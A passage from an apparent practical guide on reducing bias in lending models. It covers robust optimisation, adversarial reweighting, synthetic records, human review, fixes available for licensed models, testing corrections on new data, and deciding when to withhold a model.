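If the bank has true labels for some applicants, it should probably save many of them for testing. When Tomar hid some or all of the labels from the correction methods, the audit's choice of method changed in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels changed the choice in 54%, partly because the reruns also drew different samples of people. Missing labels in training may therefore matter less than chance, but every audit still used complete labels to measure the results, so the study gives no reason to test without them.

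### Training without protected attributes

Some methods are designed to protect disadvantaged groups without data on who belongs to them. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on the records it currently predicts worst. The firm sets the size of the smallest group it wants to protect, say 20% of the records. In a simple version with 1,000 records, the training software finds the 200 with the largest errors, adjusts the model to reduce their average error, and repeats. According to *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024), the idea is that records with large errors are more likely to come from a disadvantaged group.

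Adversarial reweighting uses two models. One learns to predict repayment, and the other looks for kinds of applicants for whom those predictions are poor and increases their weights. Because the second model relies on patterns in the recorded columns and outcomes, one odd record should have less influence.

The weakness of both methods is that a record can have a large error because its recorded outcome is wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 training records show a default when the person repaid, or the reverse. A good model will confidently predict the true outcome for most of them, which the software counts as a large error. Nearly all 50 could end up among the 200 worst records, making up a quarter of the data the method protects but only 5% of the whole. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of such misclassified cases.

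*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, 2025) showed that methods that gave more weight to difficult records could not distinguish genuine minority records from those corrupted by an attacker. In one case, these methods raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Removing suspicious records also removed genuine minority records, and in one test this lowered performance on minority groups from 55% to 41%.

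These methods can also miss unfair decisions. If the bank wrongly rejected members of group B and the firm trains a model on those decisions, rejecting the same people counts as correct, so the method does not give them more weight.

### Early promise and recent comparisons

Early results were encouraging. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) introduced adversarial reweighting to improve results for the worst-served protected groups. According to the paper, the method did worse when recorded outcomes were wrong, and a company without data on protected attributes would struggle to tell whether it had worked. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared methods on four real datasets and found that those that ignored protected attributes could do about as well as those that used them.

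Recent results on robust optimisation are mixed. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) combined it with a model that sorts people into hidden groups. Putting more weight on the worst-served people generally helped the worst-off group and left overall error fairly stable, but the gains soon levelled off. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard robust optimisation reduced the average error across groups but lowered the model's scores on its two main tasks by 2.1 and 1.4 points. A modified version raised both scores by 1.1 points.

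*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that a method without group labels was competitive with one that used them, and better on one dataset of sentence pairs. Other comparisons are weaker evidence that labels are unnecessary. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to pick the final version of every model it compared, including those trained without labels, which a firm with no labels could not do. The standard tests also often use images or text, such as photographs of birds against unusual backgrounds, and provide little evidence of how well these methods would work on data about loan applicants.

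A robustly trained model is worth including among the candidates the bank tests. Without a test, the bank cannot know whether the training protected group B or instead focused on faulty records or people who are hard to predict.

### Collecting more varied data

Small firms more often try to fix the data. Practitioners interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues described cleaning and balancing their datasets, adding artificial examples and removing sensitive columns. One reported that a model became fairer after gender and city were removed, but did not explain in the quoted answer how the team measured this. Another deleted outliers, which can remove members of a small group whose circumstances are unusual in the dataset.

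More data helps most when a model performs poorly for a group because the training data includes too few people from that group. It helps less when the recorded outcomes are unfair, because the new records will contain the same unfairness. Ceccon and colleagues' experiments with missing groups and wrong labels support this distinction.

For a lender, the most useful new records are probably repayments by people whom the old rule would have rejected. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see who repays. If it approved 100 of them and 30 defaulted, it would lose money on those loans but learn whether the cut-off is equally accurate for both groups. Ordinary approvals can't show this, however many the lender makes.

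### Adding synthetic records for rare groups

If a firm cannot find more people from a small group, it can generate artificial records. This makes the groups equal in size but does not make the data fair. Suppose a bank has 400 applicants from group A with an approval rate of 60%, and 40 from group B with a rate of 50%. If it generates 360 records similar to those from group B, the approval rates still differ by 10 percentage points, and everything the model learns about group B still comes from 40 people.

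The firm could use the generator to produce more approved members of B. This would have much the same effect as reweighing, with the added risk that the artificial applicants are unrealistic. Synthetic records make more sense when the generator can draw on information the firm lacks, such as a larger dataset at the bank.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can amplify bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 real biographies, split equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. After each round, the researchers tested how well it recognised the professions of real men and women.

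When each artificial biography began with words from a real one, the measured gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 20.4 after four. The model's general knowledge score barely changed in the first round, so a firm that monitored only overall quality would have missed the increase. When the biographies were generated differently, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then returned to about its original level, while accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

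The study used one small model and balanced the data by profession, but not by gender within each profession. Its findings are still a good reason to keep real records in every round of training. A lender that trains each new model on the previous model's decisions can create a similar loop without generating any text.

### Leaving errors to a human reviewer

Human review doesn't require data on protected attributes, and a small bank may already have staff who handle appeals. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters searching by hand on a real recruitment platform produced candidate lists that were more gender-fair than those from the AI system alone, and that more deliberation led to fairer lists. This supports giving reviewers time to think, but does not show that a quick check of an AI system's decisions would have the same effect.

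Reviewers also have to see the right cases. In the original example, the bank rejects 440 people, including 72 creditworthy members of group B. If a reviewer has time for 44 randomly chosen files, only about 7 will belong to those 72 people.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes choosing which files to review by flagging decisions that would probably change if signs of a protected attribute changed. On the Adult data, reviewing a small share of decisions reached most of the people the model had harmed in this sense. This measure counts cases that reach a reviewer, who still has to decide them correctly.

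Correcting every flagged decision automatically raised the disparate impact ratio for sex from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8, because apparently legitimate inputs such as education and working hours also differed between women and men. Reviewers who rely on the same inputs may leave the same gap. The bank should therefore record how often they overturn decisions in each group for which it has data.

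### What a firm can change in a bought model

A firm that licenses a model can usually change only what goes into it and what happens to its answers.

| Change | What it can do | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Tell a language model to ignore names, or to apply fixed criteria | Bias that appears in other wording or more realistic cases |
| Input filter | Remove names, pronouns and photographs | Proxies such as schools, career gaps and writing style |
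| Output filter | Block offensive explanations, or send certain decisions to a reviewer | Unfair decisions that look normal |
| Cut-off | Change how many people get approved, if the model gives a score | The order in which the model ranks people |

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try to reduce bias, and probably the least dependable. One practitioner told Boufaied and colleagues about rephrasing requests to a chatbot many times and keeping the versions that made it least sensitive to protected attributes. Some of those versions may have done well by chance. In Karvonen and Marks' more realistic hiring tests, instructions against bias failed.

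Changing the cut-off for everyone avoids the legal problem of separate cut-offs, but it can raise the disparate impact ratio without improving the model. If two groups' approval rates rise from 60% and 50% to 90% and 80%, the ratio increases from 0.83 to 0.89, although the gap is still 10 percentage points.

Ready-made corrections can also favour the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested several on a vendor's early warning system for students. One treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one and changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of international students wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 77%, while the figure for domestic students stayed at 44%. The same tool changed nothing when applied to gender. The firm should specify the disadvantaged group itself and check which decisions a correction changes before using it.

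### Testing a correction on new data

A correction can work on the records used to make it but fail on new applicants. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) examines this problem. The risk grows with the number of corrections the firm tries. Suppose it tries 20 that have no effect, testing each on a different sample of 400 people from group A and 40 from group B. If the true gap between the groups is 10 points, there is about an 86% chance that at least one correction will appear to reduce it to less than 2 points.

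The firm should therefore use one set of records to train the models, another to choose between them, and a third to test the chosen model once. If it has too few records for three sets, it can test the chosen model on the next few months of applicants. It should also retrain the model several times with different random starting points. On the Adult data, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) found that differences in equal opportunity between correction methods were no larger than the variation between such runs.

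The test should compare approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates in each group before and after the correction. A smaller gap is a poor result if it comes only from rejecting a larger number of creditworthy people in group A. The firm should also check subgroups, such as women in group B, if they contain enough people.

### When to withhold the model

Before the final test, the firm and the bank should agree on what result would stop a launch. Otherwise, whoever gains most from the model may make the decision. At the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, executives could overrule the fair lending team and accept the legal risk.

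The firm should withhold the model if the new data still show a serious disparity that the bank cannot justify, or if the correction helps one group by seriously harming another. It should also withhold the model if an earlier audit found a large disparity and nobody can test whether the correction worked. A confidence interval of −26 to +6 points, as in the small bank's audit, is not evidence that the disparity is gone.

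Withholding the model harms applicants if the bank's current process is worse. The firm can compare the two by running the model in the background while staff continue to make the decisions. This produces new test records without affecting any applicant, but the bank will still not learn whether the people its staff reject would have repaid. If staff approve 45% of group B and the model would approve 50% with no more defaults, a limited launch with regular checks may be better for applicants than waiting for a model with no disparity.
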